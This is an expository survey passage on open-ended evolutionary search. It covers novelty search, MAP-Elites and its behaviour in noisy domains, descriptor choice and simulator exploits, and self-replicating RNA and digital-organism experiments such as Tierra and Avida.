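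Each candidate was a list of five unbounded numbers, and mutation added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. A child joined the archive if its average distance to the three nearest archive points exceeded 0.45. The children furthest from their siblings became the next parents. Wiegand tried seven population sizes, from 2 parents with 8 children to 16 parents with 32, and a control with no population. Each version had 50 runs of 500 generations.

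He estimated cover and packing as the archive grew, and counted a search as converged once the packing estimate exceeded the cover estimate. All the versions with a population converged within 500 generations. The control did not, so he extrapolated its curves and estimated that it would converge later than any other version. He concluded that a population can speed up convergence.

The measurements do not support this conclusion well. Wiegand defines packing in terms of the smallest distance between any two archive points, but his packing estimate, as he describes it, is half the largest distance. For an archive with points at 0, 1 and 2, half the smallest distance is 0.5 and half the largest is 1. Adding a point at 10 leaves half the smallest distance at 0.5 but raises the estimate to 5. The estimate rises whenever the archive spreads outwards, even though adding a point can never increase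 true packing. A rising curve would then be a sign that the search is still expanding.

The cover estimate also has a problem. Wiegand says he drew random points from a region extending 50 units either way in each of the five dimensions, and took the largest distance from any of them to its nearest archive point. With 8 children per generation, an archive can gain at most 4,000 points in 500 generations. Even if those points were perfectly placed, some part of the region would be more than 13 units from all of them. Yet the scale on his plot for this version only goes up to about 1.25. His program probably computed something other than what he describes, and without knowing what, it is hard to interpret the crossing of the two curves.

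His algorithm also picks parents differently from ordinary novelty search. It compares children only with their siblings, not with the archive, so parent selection doesn't push the population away from places it has already explored.

Finally, he measured distances between genomes instead of behaviours. He considers this unimportant to whether an objective exists, and he may be right about that, but it matters for convergence. His mutation adds the same noise everywhere, so no genome can have more varied offspring than another. When networks control robots in a maze, however, the mutants of one network may all stop at the same wall, while those of another scatter through the corridors.

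Bowman and Grindrod provide cleaner evidence about open space by growing an archive on an unbounded plane. They picked parents at random from the archive and admitted a child if it was more than 0.5 from every existing point. Growth slowed steadily but had not stopped at 3,000 points. It slowed because the interior of a disc-shaped archive grows faster than its edge, and parents in the interior seldom have children far enough from existing points to be admitted. Picking parents only from the most recent additions made the archive grow faster, but a strong bias of this kind left holes in the interior and made the whole archive drift. These results show that this kind of search becomes less efficient in open space as the archive grows, but not that it converges.

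The theory has advanced only a little since then. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* credits a 2023 paper by Wiegand with showing that novelty search converges in archive space, but describes all such work on novelty search as preliminary.

### A population that keeps moving

The population keeps moving after the archive is full. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux and colleagues studied what happens after a search has reached every part of a bounded space. They measured evolvability, meaning how widely and evenly an individual's offspring spread over the possible outcomes. For a maze robot, they divided the floor into 2,500 squares and created 5,000 extra mutants of its network. The robot's reachability is the fraction of squares in which these mutants finish, so it is 0.2 if they finish in 500 squares. A second score, uniformity,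 is lower when most of the mutants crowd into a few of those squares.

In one study, novelty search ran for 1,000 generations on a toy problem, the hard maze, and a simulated arm that pushes a ball. Evolvability rose and stayed well above its level under goal-driven or random selection. Individuals were soon replaced by others that behaved very differently from their own parents, even long after the population had reached the whole space of behaviors. Because the population has to keep moving, the lineages that last are those whose offspring can reach distant parts of that space.

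Two comparisons support this explanation. In the first, an alternative method rewarded candidates for ending up beyond the outer boundary of everything explored so far. Evolvability sometimes rose at first but fell once the population reached the walls, because the method then favoured individuals whose offspring stayed there. In the second, the researchers replaced the population with random individuals midway through a run. Evolvability recovered quickly if the program kept updating the set it used to measure novelty, but stayed low if the researchers froze it.

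This result can hold even when the archive is full. The population keeps revisiting places it has been, so it finds nothing new at the resolution of the descriptor, and a count of types that have never appeared before, like that of Dolson and colleagues, would be zero. The population still keeps its capacity to vary. Doncieux and colleagues assume that this capacity would help a population adapt if the task changed, but they did not test it.

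Two earlier studies, one using two-legged robots and the other using mazes with narrow corridors, instead found lower evolvability under novelty search than under goal-driven search. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that few lineages can jump from one novel place to another when most mutants fall over or crash. They also note that the maze study had a population of only 25. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun either experiment.

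Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, varied how strongly the search selected for novelty. They used a simulated robot arm and recorded where it left a block. Starting from one network, they created 30 mutants at each step and chose one as the next parent, with rules ranging from always picking the most novel mutant to picking one at random. After 50 steps, stronger selection for novelty correlated with higher evolvability (rank correlation 0.71), while evolvability declined under random choice. They tested only this task.

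Gašperov and Đurasević also suspect that novelty search has its own form of deception. For example, a network's mutants might all knock the block into the same distant corner. Each mutant behaves very differently from its parent, so novelty search is likely to select it, but the mutants are all alike and don't lead to other behaviors. Gašperov and Đurasević call such points "dissimila" and compare them to the local peaks that trap a goal-driven search. They have not shown that any search gets trapped this way.

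### How the descriptor steers the search

If novelty search tends to fill a space evenly, whoever defines the space decides what the search will find. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, asked which definitions of the space help. Their answer depends on what they call descendant fitness probability, the chance that a genome will have descendants of a given fitness after some number of mutations. A good definition treats two genomes as the same if and only if their probabilities are similar.

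Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this on a 100-by-100 grid. A genome was a point that started in one corner and had to reach the opposite corner by small random steps. With the point's position as the descriptor, novelty search needed 63,440 trials on average. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a point on one side has the same chance of reaching the goal as its mirror image. When they counted mirror-image points as the same behaviour, the average fell to 27,427.

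They then folded the grid along the other diagonal, which made a behaviour space of the same size. This fold gives the goal corner the same descriptor as the starting corner, so reaching the goal no longer counts as new. Only 6 of 70 runs found the goal within two million trials. Irrelevant detail also hurt the search. 29 of 70 runs failed when the genome carried three extra points that had no bearing on the task and the descriptor recorded them all.

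Results in mazes were less predictable. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared two descriptors, a robot's final position and a record of eight positions along its route. The final position worked better in Lehman and Stanley's medium maze, but there was no significant difference in the hard maze. In a new star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, the final position did substantially worse, perhaps because very different networks got stuck in nearly the same spot. Calculating descendant fitness probability for a real task would require solving the task first, so the idea is more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them. Kistemaker and Whiteson concede that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as the original problem, and that it requires knowledge closely tied to the fitness function, which novelty search does not use.

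A poor descriptor can make novelty search worse than sampling at random. Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, looked for collective behaviours, such as circling or chasing, in simulated swarms of 24 robots. Each robot had one sensor, which detected whether another robot was straight ahead. Novelty search tested 5,000 swarms. A clustering program then sorted them into 20 groups, and a person labelled the most central swarm in each group and counted the distinct behaviours. The researchers repeated the sorting and labelling with 5,000 random swarms.

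They tried three descriptors. The first used hand-made measurements such as average speed and scatter. The second came from an image network trained on swarms, and the third came from ResNet18, an image network trained to classify ordinary pictures, with no swarms in its training data. The table gives the range of averages across six variants of each search and the share of labelled swarms that the person found uninteresting.

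| Descriptor | Behaviours, novelty search | Behaviours, random sampling | Uninteresting, novelty search | Uninteresting, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made measurements | 7.7–8.7 | 5.7–7.3 | 32–38% | 28–39% |
| Network trained on swarms | 6.7–8.0 | 6.3–8.0 | 48% | 34–35% |
| ResNet18 | 4.0–5.7 | 7.0–8.7 | 61–72% | 27% |

ResNet18 worked well for sorting random swarms into groups but poorly for guiding the search. Mattson and colleagues suggest that novelty search spent much of its time on swarms that a person would find incoherent but that differed in the network's features. The claim that novelty search samples the behaviour space uniformly implies the same result. If every tangle of robot tracks has its own place in a descriptor of 512 numbers, tangles take up most of the space, and a uniform search will find mostly tangles. Random sampling depends instead on how many genomes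 produce each behaviour. Novelty search should therefore do better than random sampling when interesting behaviours are rare among genomes but take up a good share of the behaviour space, and worse when they are common among genomes but take up little of that space.

The comparison is small, with three runs per variant, and the researchers themselves judged what was interesting. *A substrate-independent framework to characterize reservoir computers* used novelty search to explore the behaviour of randomly wired neural networks with 25 to 200 nodes. Novelty search spread further than random search in every dimension at every network size. This is an easier test because novelty search rewards spread in the behaviour space, whereas Mattson and colleagues judged the results by a standard that was not part of the search.

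They also found that the clustering step was losing some of the behaviours novelty search had discovered. When a person instead looked at the three most novel swarms after each of the 50 generations and kept the interesting ones, the average number of distinct behaviours rose to 16.7. The same person found about 12 in 150 random swarms.

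## MAP-Elites and the grid of local champions

In Mattson and colleagues' experiment, novelty search spent much of its time on incoherent swarms because it didn't measure quality. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity method that divides the behaviour space into cells. It scores candidates on quality, but they compete only with others in the same cell. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives the standard description.

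The experimenter first chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a descriptor, which may include features of the body such as height and weight. Dividing the range of each feature into intervals produces the grid. The program then runs four steps:

1. It creates a batch of random genomes, tests each one and files it in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two land in the same cell, only the higher scorer stays.
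2. It picks a filled cell at random, with equal chances for all, and makes a mutated copy of the genome there.
3. It tests the copy and finds its cell. The copy moves in if the cell is empty or the occupant has a lower score. Otherwise the program discards it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the grid has only three cells, for short, medium and tall robots, and the short cell holds a robot with a speed of 3. A mutated copy of it is medium-sized and has a speed of 1. The medium cell is empty, so the copy stays there until a medium robot with a speed of 2 replaces it. Then one of Sims's toppling towers, with a speed of 9, takes the tall cell. The other two robots stay in their cells and are still copied as often as the tower.

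MAP-Elites is only partly objective-free. Within a cell, selection is stricter than in most goal-driven searches, because a candidate never replaces a solution that has a higher score.

A filled cell never becomes empty again, so the population can't shrink to near-copies of one design, at least as measured by the descriptor. But the grid has a fixed number of cells, and Mouret and Clune concede that the method can't produce open-ended evolution because it never adds a kind of cell that was missing at the start. The method has spread despite this limit. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), in which a language model rewrites programs, stores them in a database modelled partly on MAP-Elites.

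Two numbers usually summarise a finished grid. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a solution. (Some cells may be impossible to fill, so Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that any run ever filled.) The QD-score adds up the scores of all the champions:

QD-score = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

where fᵢ is the score of the champion in the i-th filled cell. In a grid of five cells, champions with scores of 4, 7 and 9 give a coverage of 60% and a QD-score of 20. Five champions with a score of 5 each give 100% and 25, although none of them is as good as the best two in the first grid.

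### Networks, soft robots and an arm made of drainpipe

Mouret and Clune tried the algorithm on three problems. In the first, each candidate was a neural network that took input from an eight-pixel retina and had to detect whether both the left and right halves contained an object. Its score was the percentage of the 256 possible patterns it classified correctly. The descriptor recorded the network's total connection cost and its modularity, meaning how far it splits into separate clusters. The final grid had 512 by 512 cells.

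They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, and novelty search with local competition, an older quality-diversity method that rewards a candidate for being novel and for beating its 15 nearest neighbours. They ran each method 20 times. For the other three methods, they kept the best network found for each cell, so that every method ended with a grid.

MAP-Elites did significantly better than all three on coverage and on the overall quality of the grid. It also found better single networks than the ordinary algorithm, even though finding the best single network is that algorithm's only goal. Mouret and Clune attribute this to deception in the retina task. Random sampling came second on coverage, ahead of novelty search with local competition, and they could not explain why.

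The second problem was to design soft robots in a simulator. Each cube in a 10 × 10 × 10 block could be left empty or filled with stiff "bone", soft tissue or one of two kinds of muscle, and a robot's score was the distance it covered in ten simulated seconds. An earlier project with the same simulator had hardly ever produced robots with bone, despite the researchers' efforts. Mouret and Clune made the percentage of bone one axis of the grid and the percentage of filled cubes the other.

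MAP-Elites filled far more of this grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm or one with an added reward for diversity. However, its fastest robots were not significantly faster than theirs, and its robots fell further short of the best known for their cells than the other algorithms' robots did. The other two had concentrated all their trials on a few cells, while MAP-Elites had spread the same number over thousands.

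The third problem used a real arm, which Mouret and Clune built from three motors and lengths of washing-machine drainpipe. They wanted to find the greatest height the tip could reach at each of 64 horizontal positions. MAP-Elites found high positions across the whole range. Random sampling and a systematic grid search did about as well at positions where many joint settings work, but much worse where few do.

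Mouret and Clune call all these data preliminary, say they will redo every experiment, and ask readers not to draw firm conclusions. Their caution is justified, because only 20 of the 30 soft-robot runs had finished in time, and those that finish first may not be typical, while the arm experiment had too little data for reliable statistics. The draft also gives two different figures for the number of trials per arm run (640 in the main text, 420 in the methods section).

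### Stepping stones from other cells

An experimenter could also fill a grid by running a separate goal-driven search for each cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, probably because a mutated copy often lands in a different cell from its parent and beats the champion there. A cell can then receive a solution that a search confined to it would never have reached.

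They checked this by tracing ancestors in the retina task. Most champions had a parent from the same region of the grid, but many of the best had one from a moderate distance away rather than from an adjacent cell. The lineages of four randomly chosen champions, traced back to the start, crossed large parts of the grid. Each ancestor had survived because it was the best in its own cell, even if it was nothing like the champion that descended from it.

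All four lineages started from the same random network. Four is a small sample, but it suggests that a grid can be full of different behaviours while many of its genomes descend from one early success. The soft robots suggest something similar. In one run, as the share of bone rose, a fast two-legged design that looked like a rabbit gradually became a slow one that looked like a turtle with a heavy shell, but the basic gait stayed the same. Other runs produced other basic designs. Mouret and Clune present this smooth variation as a strength, which it is for studying the effect of bone. But it also means that a run can converge on one basic design if the descriptor doesn't record the design.

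*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* has since proved that stepping stones from other cells can make a large difference on problems such as choosing at most k of n items to cover as much as possible. Suppose the grid has one cell for each number of items. The cell for three items then holds the best set of three found so far, and a single mutation can add the most useful fourth item, which gives a good candidate for the next cell. Starting from the empty set, k such mutations build the set that a greedy method would choose. When extra items bring diminishing returns, that set is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible one, and no fast method can guarantee more in general.

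MAP-Elites gets there in expected time that grows only polynomially with problem size. On some instances, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps only the highest-scoring solutions needs exponential time. It discards small sets as soon as larger ones outscore them, so it can lose the small sets that lead to the best large one. The paper proves a similar result for set cover, where the task is to cover every element with the lowest total weight. Both proofs depend on error-free scores and a descriptor that marks the steps toward a solution.

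### Lucky champions

Outside such proofs, many tests do contain errors. A simulated robot may start each trial with its joints in slightly different positions, and a real one has imperfect sensors. MAP-Elites tests each candidate only once, so a champion keeps whatever score it got. Each cell therefore tends to fill with whichever candidate was luckiest, a kind of collapse caused by the rule for keeping champions.

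Suppose 100 candidates land in one cell, each with a true quality of 10, and each test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of the 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The cell's recorded score is therefore about 10 + 2.5 × 2 = 15, although no candidate has a true quality above 10.

The inflated record also keeps out real improvements. A new candidate with a true quality of 13 needs an error of more than 2 to beat a record of 15, which happens about 16% of the time. More computing time raises the recorded scores and makes the champions harder to replace. After 10,000 candidates, the record would be near 17.7, and the same new candidate would beat it about 1% of the time.

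Errors in the descriptor also put candidates in the wrong cells. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, measured how often this happens. They added random errors to both score and descriptor in three tasks: a standard mathematical test function, a simulated arm with eight joints and a simulated six-legged robot. After each run, they tested every champion another 50 times and moved it to the cell that matched its average descriptor. Fewer than 20% of the champions had been in the right cell. The corrected grids also had gaps, because several champions often belonged in the same cell, where only the best one could stay. The percentage depends on the grid, since with about 10,000 narrow cells even a small error can move a candidate into the next cell.

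Three years later, Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, compared seven methods on four noisy tasks and retested each champion 512 times. Plain MAP-Elites lost the largest share of its QD-score. On a simulated two-legged walker, its grid was significantly worse after retesting than that of a control method, which filled the same kind of grid with random candidates and never bred from its champions. Breeding from champions produces many similar candidates, and the program tests them again and again until one scores well by chance.

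The noise in a standard robot simulator can be enough to cause the problem. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) ran five methods on four simulated robots, with a million trials per run and one trial per candidate. The descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground. The table gives their averages over five runs of plain MAP-Elites. The pass mark is the score at which a robot counts as having learned to walk, and the last column is the average difference between a champion's recorded score and its mean score over ten new trials.

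| Robot | Coverage | Best recorded score | Pass mark | Average drop on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 98% | 1,507 | 2,500 | 109 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 100% | 1,823 | 3,000 | 339 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 98% | 2,603 | 2,500 | 509 |
| Walker (two legs) | 100% | 989 | 2,500 | 186 |

Only the hopper passed, but its scores did not hold up on retesting. When Tjanaka and colleagues watched the best champion, with a recorded score of 2,648, it hopped forward a few steps and fell over. Their figures for QD-score and coverage imply that the hopper champions had an average recorded score of about 1,470, so the average drop on retesting was about a third. ME-ES, a variant that estimates the direction of improvement instead of mutating at random, did worse than plain MAP-Elites on this robot, with an average drop of 631 points.

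### Retesting and deep grids

The obvious remedy is to test every candidate several times and record the average. Averaging N tests divides the standard deviation of the error by √N. In the example above, 25 tests per candidate would reduce it from 2 to 0.4, and the luckiest of 100 candidates would have a recorded score of about 11 instead of 15. This would take 2,500 tests instead of 100.

With a fixed budget, testing each candidate repeatedly means testing fewer candidates. In the 2023 comparison, a budget of 1,024 tests per generation allowed 1,024 new candidates with one test each, or 128 with eight. Repeated testing did surprisingly badly, and with the smallest budget it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suspect that it removes stepping stones. An early gait that works only some of the time has a poor average, but its descendants might have worked reliably.

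Their deep grids, from the 2020 paper, avoid retesting altogether. Each cell holds up to 50 candidates instead of one. A new candidate always gets in, and if the cell is full, it replaces an occupant chosen at random. To pick a parent, the program chooses a cell at random and then favours the higher scorers within it. A candidate that belongs in its cell tends to have offspring that land there too, so its descendants gradually take over the cell. The offspring of a candidate that landed there by luck mostly end up in other cells.

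In the 2020 tests, deep grids misjudged only about 20% of cells, but they lose the guarantee that a cell keeps its best candidate. In a full cell of 50, each candidate has only about a 36% chance of remaining after 50 more are added, however good it is. Flageat and Cully accept that this lowers the average quality within cells. In the later comparison, deep grids were the best choice on three of the four tasks but performed poorly on the hardest, the four-legged ant.

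The method that worked best on the ant admitted candidates after a single test, then retested the whole grid once per generation and kept a running average for each champion. This gives promising but unreliable gaits a chance to breed, while gaits that scored well by luck soon lose their places. Retesting every stored candidate in every generation takes so much computation that the method is realistic mainly for simulations on graphics processors.

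*Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) relies on the same hardware. The method runs 32 searches in parallel, and each one tests 512 slightly altered copies of a candidate to choose which direction to move in, so a single lucky test has little influence. On noisy tasks, it outperformed repeated testing with the same budget, and its champions were about as reliable as those from repeated testing. However, it needs 16,384 tests to produce 32 new candidates, which would be impractical on a physical robot.

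### Descriptors unrelated to quality

Coverage in the table above is close to 100% for all four robots, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Tjanaka and colleagues point out that a robot can fill many cells without walking, by standing still and lifting its feet for different lengths of time. This is trivial variation again, though here it can't continue endlessly because the grid has a finite number of cells.

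The QD-score can hide the same problem. To avoid negative totals, Tjanaka and colleagues subtracted the lowest score recorded in a task from every champion's score. For the half-cheetah, the lowest score was about −2,798, so a full grid of robots that each scored zero would have had a QD-score of about 2.86 million, higher than the 2.30 million ME-ES reached with 95% of its cells filled.

*Quality Diversity* introduces the idea of alignment. A descriptor is aligned with quality if finding new behaviours tends to lead to better ones. The two signs of alignment are that candidates with the same behaviour have similar scores, and that the best scores in neighbouring parts of the behaviour space are similar. A maze robot's final position shows both signs, because each position has exactly one distance from the goal.

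Pugh, Soros and Stanley contrasted this descriptor with one that divides a trial into five parts and records whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a search could find all of them without any robot reaching the goal. The score inside each cell was closeness to the goal, which is deceptive in a maze. With the direction descriptor, a robot in a dead end near the goal can keep a robot on the right route out of the cell if both faced the same directions. This can hardly happen with final positions, because all the robots in a cell finish in nearly the same place and their scores barely differ.

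An earlier study by the same team found that unaligned descriptors slowed the search in a simple maze. The 2016 experiments comprised 900 runs in three mazes, two of them much harder. They found that on a sufficiently deceptive problem, such a descriptor can prevent a search from finding the best solutions at all. This matters because people usually want variety that has nothing to do with quality, such as robots with different numbers of legs.

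Their remedy is to run two grids at once, one for each descriptor. Parents come equally from both, and each new candidate competes for a place in both. The final-position grid supplies robots that get through the maze, and the direction grid collects the variety the experimenter wants. *Quality Diversity* reports that combining descriptors overcame some of the difficulties, but the experimenter must already know an aligned descriptor.

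Alignment in this sense does not guarantee success either. Distance from the goal meets both conditions perfectly, yet novelty search usually failed with that descriptor in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. A descriptor also has to distinguish stepping stones from dead ends.

### Walking on elbows

In 2015, Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The score was walking speed, and the descriptor had six numbers, each the share of time one foot touched the ground. The finished grid held gaits that used the legs in different proportions. If a leg broke, the robot could try gaits from the grid and, in under two minutes, find one that still worked.

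One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it. In the simulation, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, so the starting position did not count as foot contact.

Whether this was a discovery or an exploit depends on what the cell was for. The researchers had been thinking of any contact with the ground, but the descriptor measured only contact by the feet, so walking on the elbows counted as no contact. Krcah's poles similarly satisfied their measure by raising their lowest block without jumping, but they were useless as jumpers, whereas the elbow walker did walk. The grid was meant to provide gaits for a robot that could no longer use some of its feet, and a gait that needs none of them serves that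 purpose well, unless the robot carries a camera on its back. Discovery seems the better word, provided that the gait doesn't depend on an error in the simulator. A trial on the physical robot would be the best check.

Mouret and Clune's soft robots included a clearer exploit. Robots did unusually well in one narrow strip of the grid, where about 7% of the cubes were filled. They were all upright sheets one cube thick, which some quirk of the simulator made fast. In an ordinary search, such an exploit can take over the whole population if its score is high enough. Here it couldn't spread far, because a sheet one cube thick fills at most a tenth of the block. The bulkier rabbits and turtles never had to compete with it. The researchers noticed the strip because it stood out on the map.

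The grid confines an exploit to some of its cells only if the exploit requires particular values of the descriptor. If Sims had used MAP-Elites with height as the descriptor, his toppling towers would have filled only the cells for tall creatures and left the rest to others. If he had used the number of blocks in the body instead, a creature in almost any cell could have been tall and toppled over, and the grid would have filled with towers built from different numbers of blocks. Lucky scores can also occur anywhere in the grid, since a noisy test can overrate a candidate in any cell.

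## Digital organisms that only have to survive

A person must choose a score and a descriptor before MAP-Elites can start. Digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves inside a computer's memory, need neither. A type of organism lasts as long as it makes copies at least as fast as they disappear. Lehman and colleagues compare this to natural selection, and they compare search with a fitness function to horse breeding. But survival may also have a trivial solution, since an organism can discard everything that doesn't help it make copies.

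### The RNA that lost its genes

Biochemists saw this happen to real molecules in the 1960s. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put RNA, the genetic material of the bacteria-infecting virus Qβ, in a tube with the chemical building blocks of RNA and replicase, the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, where copying began again. They made 74 transfers and cut the time per tube in stages to five minutes, which increasingly favoured molecules that the enzyme could copy quickly.

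In a cell, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for its part of the enzyme. In the tubes, the researchers supplied the enzyme, and the RNA didn't have to infect anything. After the fourth transfer it could no longer produce infectious virus, and by the 74th it had lost 83% of its length. The short version took up nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, 2.6 times as fast as the original, and each copy needed 17% as many, so new molecules appeared about 2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15 times as fast. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* describes one variant that shrank from 3,300 nucleotides to 470.

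Random fragments of the viral RNA can't complete the copying process. The surviving molecule had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence by which the enzyme recognises it, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. Mills and colleagues suspected that it had also become better at interacting with the enzyme. Selection therefore improved the molecule, but only at being copied in the tubes.

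*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* adds that this RNA did not replicate itself, because an enzyme supplied from outside copied it. That probably explains much of the collapse, since RNA that is supplied with the enzyme doesn't need to keep the gene for it. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) used RNA that carries the main gene for the same enzyme. They enclosed it, with the machinery for making proteins, in tiny water droplets in oil. Every five hours they added fresh droplets and stirred the mixture so that droplets merged and split.

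Some molecules still lost the gene. These short "parasites" relied on enzymes produced by other molecules, the "hosts". *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* states that parasites inevitably appear in even the simplest replication systems and threaten to destroy them, but that compartments such as droplets limit their spread. After 240 rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted, and one host's enzyme could copy all five. Two more runs that branched off from round 76 also diversified. The coexistence may not be fully stable, because one host soon died out when Mizuuchi and colleagues restarted the experiment with the most common molecule from each lineage.

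### Tierra's parasites and its shrinking programs

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built the best-known digital version of such an experiment, a world called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that a simulator that copies organisms must also select among them, whereas organisms that copy themselves are free to "invent their own fitness functions". He ran Tierra on a virtual computer, partly because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

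Tierra is a block of memory, called the "soup", with room for about 60,000 machine instructions. Processor time stands in for energy, and memory for space. Ray put in a single ancestor, an 80-instruction program he wrote himself. It finds its own beginning and end and calculates its length. Then it requests a free block of memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy as a new organism with its own virtual processor. It then requests another block for the next copy. Random errors supply the mutations, and a routine called the reaper frees memory by killing organisms, mostly the oldest.

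Almost any mutation breaks an ordinary machine-code program, so Ray designed a language that tolerates mutations better. It has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. A program jumps to other code by giving a short pattern, and the system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. Ray (1995) notes that 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions do nothing except form these patterns.

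This way of jumping made parasites possible. An organism could write only in its own block of memory, but it could run code belonging to others. The typical parasite had 45 instructions and no copying routine. When it called for one, the search found the matching pattern in a neighbour, and the parasite used the neighbour's routine to copy itself. It could reproduce quickly because it was short, but only with a host nearby.

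Some hosts then became immune. One kind measured itself again before every copy instead of keeping a record of its size and location, so a parasite running the host's code lost its own record. Parasites that also measured themselves again overcame this defence. In some runs, hyper-parasites appeared. After a parasite had used their code once, they replaced its record with their own, so the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that hyper-parasites drove parasites to extinction. In the uniform communities that remained, organisms evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded the groups.

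Meanwhile, programs that copied themselves unaided were getting shorter. The smallest had 22 instructions and, according to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The ancestor had 80 instructions, so length accounts for a factor of 80 / 22 ≈ 3.6, and the rest must have come from taking fewer steps to copy each instruction. Some organisms evolved a trick that programmers use, "unrolling the loop", which copies several instructions on each pass through the loop instead of one.

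The shrinking was the same kind of collapse as Spiegelman's. If every organism gets the same amount of processor time, one half as long can copy itself in about half the time, so extra code is a disadvantage unless its benefits make up for the slower copying. Ray could weaken this pressure by giving longer organisms more time. Organisms of over 23,000 instructions also appeared, though some of the larger sizes soon died out.

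The parasites and their successors formed a new ecology, because each depended on organisms that had not existed when the run began. But the parasites were also part of the trend towards shorter programs. They had lost the copying routine, and this created a new role because other organisms still had it. The weakness of this ecology is that all its roles are about copying. Tierra offered its organisms little else to do, and nothing in these results suggests that a longer run would have produced other roles.

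### Rewards for logic in Avida

In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, Ofria, Adami and colleagues describe Avida as a platform for Darwinian evolution in populations of self-replicating programs. Like Tierra, it starts from a handwritten ancestor, but its organisms can also read numbers and output a result. If the result is a logical function of the inputs, such as bitwise AND or OR, the organism receives extra processor time, so it replicates faster.

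Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues published the best-known experiment with these rewards in 2003. They rewarded organisms for performing nine logic functions. Performing the easiest doubled an organism's processor time, and performing the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two inputs agree, and it requires many instructions working together. It evolved in 23 of the 50 populations rewarded for all nine functions, but in none of the 50 rewarded only for EQU. The rewards for simpler functions kept useful pieces of code in the population until further mutations combined them.

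Avida therefore produced complex functions where Tierra had mostly produced better copiers, but this is weak evidence for dropping goals, because people chose the nine functions and decided how much to reward each one. Without those rewards, code for logic would only have slowed copying. The result shows that a series of small goals can work where a single distant goal fails, and that selection for survival is more productive when organisms can gain resources in many ways.

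Lehman and colleagues report that some Avida organisms evolved to behave differently in a test environment than in their normal one. The test determined which organisms survived, so any heritable trait that helped them pass it without slowing their replication elsewhere would spread.

### Counting useful newcomers

A person watching Tierra's parasites and hyper-parasites might easily believe that its evolution is open-ended. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics so that researchers would not have to rely on such impressions. The method has five steps:

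1. The experimenter decides what to track, such as genotypes or single genes.
2. Each tracked item gets a counter, which goes up by one for every time step in which the item exists.
3. The experimenter also runs a neutral shadow (the copy without selection), with the same mutation rate and the same numbers of births and deaths.
4. The counters in the shadow show how long items last by luck, which gives a threshold for the real run.
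5. The experimenter then follows three quantities over time: the number of items present (diversity), the average of their counters (mean cumulative activity), and the rate at which items pass the threshold (new activity).

Suppose hardly any genotype in the shadow lasts more than 50 steps. The real run has three genotypes, with counters at 400, 60 and 10. Diversity is 3 and mean cumulative activity is 470 / 3 ≈ 157. The first two genotypes have lasted longer than we would expect by chance, so they are probably useful. If the second passed 50 during the latest interval, it also counts towards new activity.

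A system passes if useful newcomers keep appearing and activity grows without bound. In 1998, Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder compared the fossil record with Echo, John Holland's simulated ecosystem. Activity was unbounded in the fossil record, bounded in Echo, and absent in Echo's neutral shadow.

Alastair Channon's Geb was the first artificial system to pass this test. Its organisms live on a grid, and each has a neural network that controls when it moves, turns, fights or reproduces. There is no fitness function. An organism's chances of survival depend mostly on the other organisms around it, so each successful newcomer changes the conditions the others face.

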